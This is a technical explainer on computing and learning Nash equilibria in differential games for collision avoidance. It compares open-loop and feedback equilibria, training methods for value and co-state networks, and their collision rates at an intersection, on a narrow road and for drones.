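The 2023 paper reports how long it took to compute 1,000 equilibrium trajectories for each game on a workstation with a 3.5 GHz Xeon processor.

| Game | State variables | Length of the game | 1,000 trajectories | One trajectory |
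| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intersection | 4 | 3 s | 83 min | 5 s |
| Two cars on a narrow road | 8 | 3 s | 250 min | 15 s |
| Two drones | 12 | 4 s | 500 min | 30 s |

A car cannot use this method on board, because the solution would arrive after the encounter had ended. (Solvers that start from a good guess and settle for a local solution are far faster.)

However, the method scales well as a source of data. Tripling the number of state variables multiplied the time by 6, while it would multiply the size of a grid with 100 points per dimension by 10¹⁶. The factor of 6 is only a rough guide because the three games also differ in their dynamics and length.

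The saving applies to one trajectory, not to a whole policy. With only ten starting values for each state variable, the intersection problem would take 10,000 solutions, or about 14 hours, and the drone problem would take 10¹² solutions and nearly a million years on the same workstation. Each solution yields more than one data point, because the rest of an open-loop equilibrium is still an equilibrium from any state along its path. The group stores the solution every 0.1 s for both players, which gives 62 points per trajectory at the intersection. A neural network is still needed to fill in the states between the trajectories.

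### The term that open-loop solutions leave out

The car on the road needs a feedback policy, but Pontryagin's conditions give an open-loop equilibrium. With a single decision maker, open-loop and feedback solutions give the same trajectory if there are no disturbances. Rowold, Langmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* that this is generally not true for several players with different losses, even without disturbances. They found that racing cars on a straight can behave in fundamentally different ways under the two kinds of equilibrium.

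The difference comes from one term. Let H₁ be player 1's Hamiltonian and u₂* player 2's equilibrium policy. Player 1's co-state, which now covers the full state x of both cars, follows

open-loop: λ₁′ = −∂H₁/∂x,
feedback: λ₁′ = −∂H₁/∂x − (∂u₂*/∂x)·(∂H₁/∂u₂).

The added term is the product of how player 2's control responds to a change in the state and how much that response matters to player 1. If car 1 creeps forward, car 2 may brake, and a feedback player takes this into account when deciding whether to creep. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (Janani S K, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea in discrete time, by including in a feedback player's optimisation the constraint that the other player's future controls will follow its own policy.

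The extra term is also why the group solves the open-loop problem. Evaluating ∂u₂*/∂x requires information about what player 2 would do slightly off the trajectory, which a single trajectory does not contain. Finding it means solving for the neighbouring states, and then for their neighbours, which leads back to the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equations.

In a zero-sum game the term vanishes wherever player 2 is free to adjust its control, for the same reason that ripples in the values do not grow there. Converting open-loop solutions into feedback laws is therefore better justified in that case. *From open-loop representations to closed-loop feedback implementations in differential games* (Braun, Molloy and colleagues, 2026) does this for a pursuer that tries to keep a faster but less agile evader in view. A network trained on open-loop solutions reproduced their trajectories almost perfectly.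 Problems arose on the line where the best control jumps between two equally good options. There, a player who can update its control more often gains an advantage because it sees which way the other has committed. When the pursuer updated every 0.2 time units and the evader every 0.01, the evader escaped after 3.23 time units instead of 3.44.

### A game that can be solved by hand

Two players control a single number x, with x′ = u₁ + u₂. Player i's loss is the integral of x² + uᵢ² over an infinite time horizon. Both players want x near zero, but each would rather the other pushed it there.

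By symmetry, look for an equilibrium in which each player uses u = −p·x for some number p. The value then has the form p·x² in the feedback case. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation requires the loss per second plus the rate of change of the value to be zero:

x² + p²x² + 2px·(−2px) = 0, so 3p² = 1 and p = 0.577.

In the open-loop case, the player's Hamiltonian is λ(u₁ + u₂) − x² − u₁². The co-state equation is λ′ = 2x, and the best control is u₁ = ½λ. Since u₁ = −px, λ = −2px. Substituting x′ = −2px gives λ′ = 4p²x, so 2p² = 1 and p ≈ 0.707.

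The co-state equation also gives the feedback answer once the extra term is included. Player 2's control changes by −p for each unit of x, so the equation becomes λ′ = 2x + pλ. Substituting λ = −2px gives 4p² = 2 − 2p², which again simplifies to 3p² = 1.

| | Each player's control | Each player's loss from x = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback equilibrium | −0.577x | 0.577 |
| Open-loop equilibrium | −0.707x | 0.530 |
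| Lowest total loss | −x | 0.500 |

Under feedback, if one player pushes less, x stays larger for a while and the other player pushes harder in response. Each player relies on this response, so both push less and end up worse off. Under open loop, the other player's schedule does not react, so neither player can exploit a response.

A network trained on open-loop solutions learns to play −0.707x in every state x, so each player now faces an opponent who reacts to the state instead of following a fixed schedule. If player 2 follows this rule, player 1's best reply is −0.518x, which lowers player 1's loss from 0.530 to 0.518, or about 2%. The learned rule is therefore not quite a feedback equilibrium, but neither player can gain much by deviating from it.

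The open-loop and feedback trajectories differ more in other games. According to *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025), it is well known that they often diverge greatly in general-sum games. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (2023) constructs two-player examples with linear motion and quadratic losses in which the feedback trajectory is robust to inaccurate observations and the open-loop trajectory is not.

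### A bound on the gap, for simpler games

Model predictive control turns repeated open-loop solutions into a feedback rule, but that rule is not in general the feedback equilibrium. In the scalar game, a player that looks ahead over a horizon T uses p = tanh(√2·T)/√2, which approaches the open-loop value of 0.707 as T grows. At T = 0.81, p is 0.577, so a solver with this short horizon would match the feedback equilibrium.

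Van den Broek (2002) used this effect by tuning only the horizon. Varga and colleagues also tune a loss added at the end of each short game, so that the repeated open-loop solutions come as close as possible to satisfying the feedback equations. In an example with two state variables, the largest deviation from the feedback equilibrium fell from 0.14 with van den Broek's method to 0.010. With four state variables, it fell from 0.051 to 0.027.

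They also prove an upper bound on the distance between the two trajectories at every moment, proportional to the starting distance from the target and to the mismatch between the two sets of control gains (the p's of the scalar game). The bound starts at zero, rises to a peak, and decays as both systems settle. For the scalar game with a long horizon, it is exact and peaks at 7.4% of the starting value of x. With more dimensions it becomes loose because it ignores the directions in which errors cancel. In the two-variable example the bound was 0.0155 and the actual distance was 0.010. In the four-variable example the bound was 0.371 and the actual distance was 0.027, so the bound was nearly 14 times too large.

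The theorem covers only infinite-horizon games with linear motion, quadratic losses and no constraints on the state or the controls. The bound therefore does not apply to the intersection game, which has a collision penalty, acceleration limits and a 3 s horizon. Using the bound also requires the gains of the feedback equilibrium. In a linear-quadratic game these come from a set of algebraic equations, but in the intersection game finding them would require solving the equations that the open-loop method avoids.

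### The check against a grid

Zhang and colleagues therefore relied on the comparison of BVP and grid values described earlier. Because the difference shrank on the finer grid, they concluded that open-loop solutions are reasonable training data for a network meant to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equations. They also found that the BVP values were similar to the values from a network trained on these equations without any solved equilibria.

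Many starts in the grid comparison do not test whether the two kinds of equilibrium agree. The grid covers positions from 15 to 40 m for both cars, and both start at their target speed. Cars that start far enough apart to miss each other can hold that speed, so their loss is practically zero under any method. States where a crash is unavoidable were assigned a fixed value. The only informative starts are those where the cars would interfere but can still avoid each other. The comparison also checked only the values, but a controller uses their gradients to choose its actions.

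Agreement should be good over part of that band. When car 1 is clearly ahead, its loss hardly depends on car 2's speed, so the extra term in its co-state equation is small. Car 2's loss depends heavily on car 1, but car 1 barely reacts to car 2, so car 2's extra term is small too. The gap should be widest when the cars start nearly level, because both then have to adjust. These starts also produce most of the close calls.

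This check isn't possible for the narrow road or the drones, because solving on a grid is infeasible in eight or twelve dimensions. In those games the BVP solutions are both the training data and the reference for the tests, since the group counts collisions only from starts where the BVP solution is safe. If the open-loop solutions are systematically wrong, the tests will not show it.

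## Training a neural network to approximate the value function

For the intersection, each player has its own value network, which takes the state and the time as input and outputs that player's value. Zhang and colleagues compared five ways of training such networks in their 2023 paper, which *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* published in 2024. The methods differ in what they penalise during training and in where the training points come from.

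### From a value to an acceleration

A value on its own does not steer a car. At every control step, the controller does three things:

1. It computes the slopes of the network's output with respect to the state. Training software already does this by *automatic differentiation*, which applies the chain rule through the layers and gives the network's exact slopes.
2. It puts the slopes into the Hamiltonian.
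3. It picks the control that maximises the Hamiltonian, within the limits.

For the intersection, the last step sets the control to minus half the co-state, u₁ = −½ ∂V₁/∂v₁. For a car that can also turn, with a cost of 100ω² for a turning rate ω, the same calculation gives ω = −(1/200) ∂V₁/∂ψ, where ψ is the heading.

The controls depend only on the slopes of the value function, and a network can approximate the values well but the slopes poorly. In the earlier example of the car that has cleared the crossing at 20 m/s with 1 s left, the value is 2 and its slope in speed is 2. If the network adds a ripple of amplitude 0.1 that repeats about every 0.3 m/s, the value is wrong by at most 5%, but the slope can be anywhere from 0 to 4, so the controller may brake at 2 m/s² or not at all.

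### Supervised learning

The most direct method trains the network on solved equilibria. Each solution of the boundary value problem (BVP) supplies the value at every stored point and, through the co-state, its gradient. The loss has a term for each:

L₂ = sum over points of |V̂ − V| + C₂ ‖∇V̂ − ∇V‖,

where V̂ is the network's output and C₂ is a weight.

For the intersection, the group solved the game from 1,700 initial states, which took 142 minutes and gave 105,400 data points. Training the network took another 52 minutes. The loss does not measure the network's error at states far from every solved trajectory.

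### Physics-informed networks

A *physics-informed neural network* (PINN) needs no solved equilibria. The training program draws random states and times, computes the network's slopes there, and measures by how much they fail to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs (HJI) equations. This error is the *residual*. The loss for player 1 is

L₁ = sum over points of |∂V̂₁/∂t + min over u₁ of [l₁ + ∇V̂₁·f]| + C₁ |V̂₁(x, T) − g₁(x)|,

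and player 2 has the same loss with the indices swapped. The second term ties the network to the known loss at the end of the game.

Generating a random state takes almost no compute, so the group could use 122,000 of them, spread over the whole range of positions and speeds the cars can reach. The group trained the network backwards in time, with a schedule from DeepReach, a PINN solver for zero-sum games by Bansal and Tomlin (2021). The network first learned only the losses at the end of the game for 10,000 steps, then trained for 260,000 more on points from a time window that gradually widened towards the start of the game.

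### Why random samples miss the jump

Zhang and colleagues use a toy equation to explain why a PINN fails when the value jumps. Take a function V(x) between x = −1 and x = 1, with V(1) = 0 and

dV/dx = δ(x),

where δ is an infinitely narrow spike at x = 0 with area 1. Starting from the right-hand end, where V is 0, and moving left, nothing changes until x = 0. There V drops by 1. The correct solution is 0 to the right of the spike and −1 to the left.

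A PINN is trained at randomly sampled points, and the probability that any of them is exactly 0 is zero. At every sampled point, the equation requires a slope of zero. The function V = 0 everywhere satisfies both this condition and V(1) = 0, so its loss is exactly zero even though it is wrong over half the interval. Sampling more random points does not fix this.

Random points can hit a spike that has some width, but not reliably. If the spike is 0.001 wide, 1,000 points all miss it with probability 61%. At the intersection, the group's softened collision penalty has edges about 0.9 m wide. If the crossing is 5 m long, these edges cover about 0.2% of the 90 m by 90 m of road positions, so around 270 of the 122,000 samples fall on them.

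The HJI equations can have this problem because they fix the value only at the end of the game. The group notes in its 2022 conference paper that a PINN can learn the toy solution if V(−1) = −1 is also given. This condition rules out the zero function, since V must then change by 1 somewhere. But if the spike is infinitely narrow, the sampled points still contain no information about where V changes.

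### Hybrid learning

Two solved points, one on each side of the spike, are enough to reveal the step. *Hybrid learning* uses this by minimising L₁ + L₂. The solved equilibria provide training data where the value changes sharply, and the random points cover the space between the trajectories with little computation.

For the intersection, the group used 1,000 solved trajectories and 60,000 random states. It trained the network on the solved data alone for 100,000 steps, then on both sets for another 100,000. Someone still has to know where to look for informative trajectories. The group drew both cars' starts from the same narrow range because conflicts are most likely between cars that start nearly level.

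### Value hardening

*Value hardening* also uses no solved equilibria. It first trains a PINN on an easier game, in which the edges of the collision penalty are so gradual that many random points land on them. It then repeatedly sharpens the edges a little and continues training the same network. The group used 50 such steps of 5,400 iterations each.

As the edges sharpen, fewer samples land on them, so the last and most important steps of training have the fewest useful samples. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that drawing more samples near the edges could help.

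The number of training iterations also grows with the number of state variables. In a side experiment, the group hardened the penalty only up to a shape parameter of 0.1, which spreads the edge over about 44 m. The intersection game then took 20,000 iterations per step to converge, and a game with eight state variables took more than 110,000. The real penalty has a shape parameter of 5 and an edge 50 times narrower, so it presumably requires even more iterations.

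In *Physics-Informed Learning for Multiplayer Differential Games*, Adams, Cullen and Alpcan (2026) smooth out kinks in the value function by subtracting a multiple ν of its total curvature from each player's equation, and they reduce ν towards zero during training. They test this on pursuit games and leave hard constraints, such as collision avoidance, to future work.

### The epigraphical method

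The *epigraphical method* removes the jump by giving each player a budget z as an extra state variable. The budget falls at the rate at which the player incurs losses, z′ = −l. Let c measure how badly the cars violate the collision constraint, with c ≤ 0 meaning safe. The augmented value is

W(x, z, t) = the larger of (the worst c from now to the end) and (the end loss − the budget left).

W is zero or negative exactly when the player can finish safely without exceeding the budget. The original value is the smallest z for which this holds. (The *epigraph* of a function is the region on or above its graph, which here is the set of budgets that suffice.)

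The earlier example of the stalled car shows how W avoids the original value's jump to infinity. The approaching car covers at least 37.5 m, so the original value is finite from 38 m away and infinite from 37 m. Let c be the distance by which the car has entered the crossing. With a large budget, W is then −0.5 from 38 m and +0.5 from 37 m, and it changes gradually in between.

Zhang and colleagues extended the method from zero-sum to general-sum games and gave the network a fixed structure, W = max{A(x, t), B(x, t) − z}. A is meant to predict the worst future constraint violation, and B is meant to predict the loss when the constraint is ignored.

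### Four games on a similar budget

The group tested the five methods on the intersection and three other simulated games. In the narrow-road game, two cars drive towards each other and count as colliding if they come within 1.5 m. In the lane-change game, two cars start side by side and swap lanes within 4 s. In the drone game, two drones with small tilt angles fly across each other's path and must stay at least 0.9 m apart.

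The group matched all the methods except the epigraphical one by total computing time, counting both solving equilibria and training. The epigraphical method failed to converge on the same computing budget, so the group gave it two to three times as long (600 to 880 minutes) on a far more powerful graphics card.

For each test the group drew 600 starts from which the BVP solution is collision-free, let the trained networks control both players, and counted collisions. These are the results for networks with the *tanh* activation function:

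| Game | Budget (min) | Hybrid | Hardening | Epigraphical | Supervised | PINN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intersection, both aggressive | 195 | 0.00% | 0.67% | 42.3% | 1.67% | 84.8% |
| Narrow road | 420 | 1.67% | 95.2% | 48.3% | 2.17% | 81.3% |
| Lane change | 430 | 0.00% | 23.0% | 46.2% | 0.33% | 30.2% |
| Two drones | 710 | 0.00% | – | – | 0.17% | 75.8% |

The group left hardening and the epigraphical method out of the drone test because they had done badly in the two games before it.

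The clearest result is that the methods that use solved equilibria, hybrid and supervised learning, outperform those that do not. They stay at or below 2.17% in every row, while the plain PINN never gets below 30%. Hardening nearly matches them at the intersection but fails on the narrow road, where the state has eight variables instead of four.

The plain PINN's 84.8% collision rate at the intersection is about what one would expect if the cars ignored each other. If the road is 70 m long, as in the narrow-road game, and a car is 3 m long and 1.5 m wide, the crossing runs from about 34 to 39 m. Two cars that just slow to 18 m/s would overlap there from roughly 85% of the test starts. Four other failed trainings in the same game, with other activation functions, ended between 84.0% and 85.1%. These networks had probably learned a value function that leaves out the other car, the intersection's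 version of "zero everywhere".

### How much better is hybrid than supervised?

Much of hybrid learning's advantage over supervised learning rests on a handful of collisions. On the narrow road, 1.67% is 10 collisions and 2.17% is 13. In the lane change it was none against two, and for the drones none against one. These differences are too small to separate the methods. (A count of zero in 600 also leaves room for a true rate of up to about 0.5%.)

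The evidence is better at the intersection, where hybrid learning had no collisions and supervised learning had 10. If the two methods were equally safe, all 10 collisions would come from the same method about 1 time in 500. When both players were non-aggressive, and so had wider collision zones, hybrid learning had 8 collisions and supervised learning had 26.

The group set out to test whether hybrid learning is best in every case and concludes that it outperforms the other methods, but hardening had a lower collision rate in one setting. With one aggressive and one non-aggressive player, the rate was 0.50% for hardening, 3.50% for hybrid learning and 4.50% for supervised learning.

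The comparison also depends on choices outside the methods themselves:

- The test starts come from the same range as the solved trajectories, which favours the methods trained on them. The group did repeat the intersection test with starts spread over 15 to 30 m along the road instead of 15 to 20 m. Hybrid, hardening and supervised learning each had a 0.20% collision rate there for two aggressive cars. But cars that start further apart conflict less often, and even the plain PINN fell to 35.2%, so this was an easier test as well as a less familiar one.
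- Equal computing time means equal time on one workstation, with an older processor solving the equilibria and older graphics cards doing the training. Faster graphics cards alone would shift the balance towards the methods that only train.
- The paper gives a single collision rate per method, with no spread over repeated trainings. The plain PINN's rate on the narrow road was 98.8% in the 2022 version and 81.3% in the later one, after changes that included longer training, while the rates for hybrid and supervised learning were identical in both.

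### Accurate values and crashes

Lower value errors did not mean fewer collisions. The table gives the average errors along the test trajectories for two aggressive cars at the intersection.

| Method | Error in value | Error in acceleration (m/s²) | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid | 0.46 | 0.09 ± 0.10 | 0.00% |
| Hardening | 4.17 | 0.34 ± 0.19 | 0.67% |
| Epigraphical | 28.30 | 0.85 ± 3.92 | 42.3% |
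| Supervised | 0.57 | 0.12 ± 0.36 | 1.67% |
| PINN | 3.39 | 0.96 ± 4.19 | 84.8% |

The plain PINN has a smaller value error than hardening but more than a hundred times as many collisions. Its average acceleration error is nearly three times as large, and the spread of that error is 22 times as large, so it is occasionally wrong by several m/s². Cars that avoid a crash usually brake only modestly, so the true value along a safe trajectory is small. A network that does not account for collisions therefore has only a small value error on average.

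Zhang and colleagues found that the epigraphical network was good at identifying the starts from which a collision is unavoidable, and more accurate at this than the hybrid network. Yet the epigraphical controller crashed from 42.3% of the safe starts, and the hybrid controller from none. This can happen because the controller relies on the slopes of W to avoid a collision, while classifying a state as safe requires only the sign of W.

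To test this explanation, the group retrained both kinds of network on identical data, with and without the gradient term in L₂. The epigraphical network was comparable to the hybrid one with the term but still did worse without it, even though it now had solved values to learn from. Removing the term also made the hybrid network worse. The paper shows these results as trajectory plots for one game and gives no collision rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

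The network's structure may have made matters worse. Wherever A is larger than B − z, W does not depend on the budget, so effort drops out of the Hamiltonian and the best control is full throttle or full braking. Wherever B − z is larger, the controller follows B. If B really leaves out the constraint, the car drives as though the crossing were empty until A is close to zero, then brakes or accelerates as hard as it can. A small error in A is then enough to cause a crash. Training on gradients from solved equilibria would help because those gradients include the cost of yielding early.

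At the intersection, the paper sets c to 1 inside the crossing and 0 outside, which violates the method's assumption that c varies continuously. On the narrow road, c is based on the distance between the cars and does vary continuously, but the collision rate was still 48.3%.

Gradient accuracy does not explain every result. With one aggressive and one non-aggressive player, hardening had more than twice the average acceleration error of hybrid learning (1.10 against 0.49 m/s²) but a seventh as many collisions. An average over trajectories gives the half second that determines which car goes first the same weight as any other. A controller that brakes too much can also avoid collisions despite being inaccurate.

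### The choice of activation function

An *activation function* is the simple function each unit of a network applies to its input. The group tried *tanh*, which is S-shaped; *relu*, which is zero for negative inputs and a straight line for positive ones; and a sine wave. The choice of activation function mattered more than whether training was hybrid or supervised.

| Game | Method | tanh | relu | sine |
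| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intersection | Hybrid | 0.00% | 19.8% | 28.7% |
| Intersection | Supervised | 1.67% | 2.50% | 19.5% |
| Narrow road | Hybrid | 1.67% | 65.2% | 1.67% |
| Narrow road | Supervised | 2.17% | 67.7% | 3.17% |
| Two drones | Hybrid | 0.00% | 34.0% | 0.00% |
| Two drones | Supervised | 0.17% | 0.67% | 0.17% |

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slope is constant on each piece and jumps between pieces. The controller's acceleration therefore changes in steps. This is a bigger problem for a loss based on the HJI equations than for supervised learning, because the HJI loss has to adjust slopes that cannot vary smoothly. This explanation fits the results for the intersection and the drones, where ReLU hurt hybrid learning far more than supervised learning. It doesn't explain the narrow road results, where both methods failed.

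Smooth variants of ReLU did about as well as tanh. Sine activations worked in three games but failed at the intersection, probably because their frequency needs tuning for each problem. DeepReach popularised sine networks for this kind of problem, so a group that tested only sine could have concluded that hybrid learning does not work at intersections. Larger networks brought no significant improvement.

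### Kinks are enough to mislead a PINN

Learning can also fail when the value is continuous, without the jump that causes the failure in the toy equation. Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Low Residuals, Wrong Value* by training PINNs on a pursuit game whose value has kinks but no jumps and has an exact formula. A pursuer with speed 1.2 chases an evader with speed 1 around a closed loop, or its equivalent in two or four dimensions, and the value is the time to capture.

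A standard network given sines and cosines of the position as inputs learned the wrong value function in all 30 runs, even though its residual was small each time. In the median run, its value was within 5% of the correct one at 44% of states on the loop, 33% in two dimensions and 16% in four.

The wrong solutions are of the same kind as the zigzag in the corridor with two exits. They have extra valleys, as if the evader could be caught in places where it can't be. A smooth network has to round off the bottom of each valley over a narrow strip, and only samples in that strip produce an error. Training can therefore lower the loss by sharpening the valley, which narrows the strip but leaves the wrong values on both sides.

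Giving the network the right inputs helped. A network that received both the players' displacement and the shortest distance between them found the correct value in all 30 runs. Another network computed a value for each way round the loop and kept the smallest, and it found the correct value in 27 of 30 runs. A network that received only the displacement, the input closest to what the intersection networks receive, was accurate in one and two dimensions. In four dimensions, the number of state variables at the intersection, it was correct at only 69% of states in the median run.

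This matters for the epigraphical method because W is continuous but still has kinks. Hybrid learning is less vulnerable because a false valley would conflict with the solved values wherever a trajectory passes near it.

Jimenez and colleagues also offer a check that needs no exact solution. In their game the correct value can have peaks but no valleys, so they compare the value at each point with the average of its neighbours on either side and flag any sharp valley. The check relies on the Hamiltonian being convex, which holds when the state is the players' relative position. They note that no such one-sided rule exists for games whose Hamiltonian is neither convex nor concave. They also describe methods that change the loss, such as replacing exact slopes with differences between neighbouring points, using a scheme that selects the correct solution. The theory behind those methods covers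 single equations, so it does not carry over directly to the two coupled equations of a general-sum game.

### What a small residual does guarantee

Adams and colleagues prove a guarantee that survives in general-sum games. It concerns *regret*, the most a player could gain by switching to another policy while the others keep theirs. If every player uses the control that its own network implies, player i's regret is at most

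T(2δ₁ + 2νM) + 2δ₂,

where T is the length of the game, δ₁ the largest residual anywhere, δ₂ the largest error at the end of the game, ν the smoothing that remains and M the largest curvature of the network.

The proof follows the network's value along a trajectory. Apart from the smoothing, the value differs from the incurred losses only by the residual, so the predicted and actual totals differ by at most Tδ₁ + δ₂. The proof applies this bound twice, once when the player follows the policy and once when it deviates, which gives the factors of 2. It does not require a unique solution, and it guarantees that the policies are close to some equilibrium, though not necessarily the one the designer intended.

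The bound uses the largest residual over all states, whereas training reduces the average over sampled states. Software that computes guaranteed limits on a network's output can find the largest residual, but the limits become loose as networks and state spaces grow. In a 10-second two-player pursuit, the bound on regret was 1.3. In a game with four players and 24 state variables, the bound was 22, while an estimate from the training loss was 0.059.

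For the intersection, guaranteeing that neither driver could gain more than 10 by deviating would require the residual to stay below about 1.7 per second in every state, even with no terminal error and no smoothing left. This would be a strict requirement, because the collision penalty changes by thousands per second within a metre of road.

### Avoiding the gradient

If the slopes of the learned value function are the weak point, a controller could try to avoid using them. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, simulate one short step from the current state with a control at its upper limit and another with it at its lower limit. They use the network to evaluate both resulting states and choose the control that leads to the better value. With a car at 18 m/s, for example, they would compare the value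 at 19 m/s, after 0.1 s of full throttle, with the value at 17.5 m/s, after 0.1 s of full braking.

In one benchmark, two cars approach each other on a road that a stranded vehicle partly blocks, and one has to give way early. The method succeeded in 99.7% of runs, against 2.5% for a PINN-based solver. Most of that gap has causes other than the comparison of values. Versions that trained the policy in more usual ways but kept the rest of the method, including separate networks for successive stretches of time, still succeeded in 81% to 92% of runs.

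The cars in that benchmark cooperate, and the method assumes that the best control is always at a limit, which is true when only safety counts. At the intersection, each player's objective also penalizes effort, so the best acceleration usually lies between the limits and the controller needs both the size and the sign of the value function's slope. Another option is to train a network to output the co-state itself.

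## Learning the co-state instead of the value

A controller built on a value network has to differentiate the network at every step, and small ripples in the learned value can cause large errors in its gradient. In their 2025 paper on the equilibrial Hamiltonian, Zhang and colleagues avoid this by training a network to output the co-state directly. They also argue that the co-state is simpler than the value in collision-avoidance games, so a network should need fewer solved equilibria to learn it.

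Training on value gradients is an old idea. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) connects it with dual heuristic programming, a form of reinforcement learning that Werbos described in 1992. The Arizona State group adds an argument based on the shape of the collision zone.

### Steps and straight lines

The argument needs two assumptions. One is that the motion is linear, meaning that the rate of change of each car's state is a fixed matrix A times the state plus a fixed matrix B times the control. The intersection's equations, d′ = v and v′ = u, have this form. The other is that the collision loss φ equals a constant r inside the collision zone and zero outside it. Pontryagin's principle then gives each player's co-state the equation

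λ′ = −Aᵀλ + ∇φ,

where ∇φ is the slope of the collision loss with respect to the player's own state. Away from the edge of the zone this slope is zero, and the remaining term contains neither car's position nor speed. The co-state therefore follows a course that its current value determines completely, whatever the cars do. At the edge, ∇φ is an infinitely narrow spike and the co-state jumps.

At the intersection, the position part λd stays constant between jumps and the speed part λv changes at a constant rate. Zhang and colleagues write the position part as

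λd(t) = α − q between an entry time t_in and an exit time t_out, and λd(t) = α otherwise,

where α = 0.000001 is the credit for each metre travelled and q is the size of the jump. The speed part has the known end value −2(v(T) − 18) and follows from λv′ = −λd. A player's whole co-state trajectory then comes down to four numbers: λv(T), t_in, t_out and q. Storing both parts every 0.1 s would take 62.

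The paper's general formula for linear motion adds and removes a constant q in every part of the co-state. This is right for λd but not for λv, which ramps instead of stepping. The group's equations for the intersection handle the ramp correctly.

### Five kinds of interaction

In the picture of a point moving past a box, the left edge of the box is where car 1 enters the crossing and the right edge is where it leaves. The bottom and top edges mark the same events for car 2. The point only moves up and to the right, so it can enter through the left or bottom edge and leave through the right or top edge. This gives four kinds of route through the box, and a fifth kind misses it. A player's co-state jumps only at the edges that its own car crosses.

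| Route | What happens | Player 1's jumps | Player 2's jumps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misses the box | The cars never overlap | none | none |
| In left, out right | Car 1 drives through while car 2 is in the crossing | entry and exit | none |
| In bottom, out top | Car 2 drives through while car 1 is in the crossing | none | entry and exit |
| In left, out top | Car 1 drives in on car 2, which then gets out | entry | exit |
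| In bottom, out right | Car 2 drives in on car 1, which then gets out | exit | entry |

Four of the five rows describe crashes, which equilibrium players avoid whenever they can. Zhang and colleagues answer that near misses produce co-states of similar shape because the collision penalty is softened, which the boundary value problem (BVP) solver needs anyway. They fit q to each solved trajectory by least squares.

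The most important close calls resemble the last two rows. Suppose car 2 goes first and car 1 waits barely long enough. The route then passes the top left corner of the box, where car 1 reaches its entry edge as car 2 reaches its exit edge. Car 1 would gain from being further back and car 2 from being further forward, so both co-states jump once, at almost the same moment. The four-number formula still covers this case if t_in is set to the start of the game.

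### One car, worked through

Take a car that starts at its target speed of 18 m/s in a 3 s game, with t_in = 0, t_out = 1 s and q = 10, and ignore α. Its λd is −10 during the first second and 0 afterwards, so λv rises by 10 during the first second and then stays constant. The acceleration is half of λv. It therefore rises by 5 m/s² and then stays at some constant c:

u(t) = c − 5(1 − t) up to 1 s, and u(t) = c after that.

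Over the 3 s, the constant adds 3c to the speed and the ramp removes 2.5 m/s, so the final speed is v(T) = 15.5 + 3c. Dividing the end condition by 2 gives c = 18 − v(T) = 2.5 − 3c, so c = 0.625.

The car first brakes at 4.375 m/s², then eases off the brakes and accelerates gently from 0.875 s onwards. It ends at 17.375 m/s, 3.85 m behind where it would have been at constant speed. The purpose of the braking is to put it 1.35 m behind that position at 1 s, when the other car clears the crossing.

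The manoeuvre adds about 6.8 to the player's loss, of which 6.4 is for effort and 0.4 for the final speed. If the car had to be another centimetre further back at 1 s, the loss would rise by about 0.1, which is q times 1 cm. So q is the rate at which the loss rises per extra metre of room needed. For a car with this start and timing, q is 7.4 times the room needed in metres. Once the car needs more than about 1.55 m, it reaches the braking limit of 5 m/s², and the simple formula for u no longer holds.

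Reversing the sign of q makes the car speed up to get out of the way. It accelerates at 4.375 m/s² at first and ends 3.85 m ahead of where it would have been.

### How two cars split the work

With a sharp penalty, the starting state does not determine q. Suppose the crossing runs from 34 to 39 m and both cars are travelling at 18 m/s, with car 1 at 16 m and car 2 at 19 m. If neither reacts, car 1 enters after 1.00 s and car 2 leaves after 1.11 s, so both are in the crossing for about a tenth of a second.

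If car 2 goes first, every handover time between those two moments gives an open-loop equilibrium with its own pair of q's. If car 1 plans to enter at exactly the handover time, car 2's best reply is to speed up just enough to be out by then. If car 2 plans to leave at that time, car 1's best reply is to brake just enough to arrive then. At one end of the range only car 2 adjusts its speed, and at the other end only car 1 does.

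The softened penalty removes this freedom. Outside the edges, its slope is about five times the penalty for either car, so when both players use the true zone, their jumps are about equal in size and opposite in sign. The q in the training data is thus partly a product of the softening. This is harmless when both cars use the same trained network, but the original game does not require another driver to split the work of avoiding a collision in that way.

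### Is the co-state easier to learn?

A short description of a trajectory may still be hard to predict from the starting state. As evidence that it is easy to predict here, Zhang and colleagues plot the value and q across starting positions and times. Near close calls, the value changes steeply with car 1's position. Player 1's q falls into roughly three levels, which correspond to speeding up when ahead, slowing down when behind, and holding speed when the cars are far apart. They conjecture, without proof, that learning the co-state "boils down to a classification".

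The worked example supports a weaker version of this claim. Among starts where the car yields, q grows in proportion to the room the car needs, while the loss grows with the square of that room. This makes q easier to fit than the loss, but q is still a continuous quantity rather than a category.

The switch between levels is harder to learn. At the line where the order of the cars changes, q jumps from positive to negative. The group's network computes q through smooth functions, so at the line it must output a value in between, and a q near zero makes the car hold its speed. Averaging two stored accelerations across a jump in a lookup table fails in the same way. A network that first classified the interaction as one of the five kinds and then predicted the numbers for that kind would keep the switch sharp, but the group did not build one.

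### Choosing which game to solve next

Each training example requires a BVP solution, which takes about 5 s. *Active learning* spends these solutions where the network is most likely to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues can check a prediction without solving the game, because a correct co-state has to satisfy Pontryagin's equations:

1. The network predicts the co-states for a candidate start.
2. A simulation drives both cars forward with the accelerations that these co-states imply, which gives the state at the end of the game.
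3. Starting from that end point, a second simulation runs Pontryagin's equations for state and co-state backward in time.
4. The size of the difference between the predicted co-states and the backward ones is the candidate's score. A perfect prediction scores zero.
5. The BVP solver computes the equilibrium for the candidates with the highest scores, and the network trains again with these solutions added.

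The saving comes from step 3, because the backward run has all its conditions at one end and needs only a single pass.

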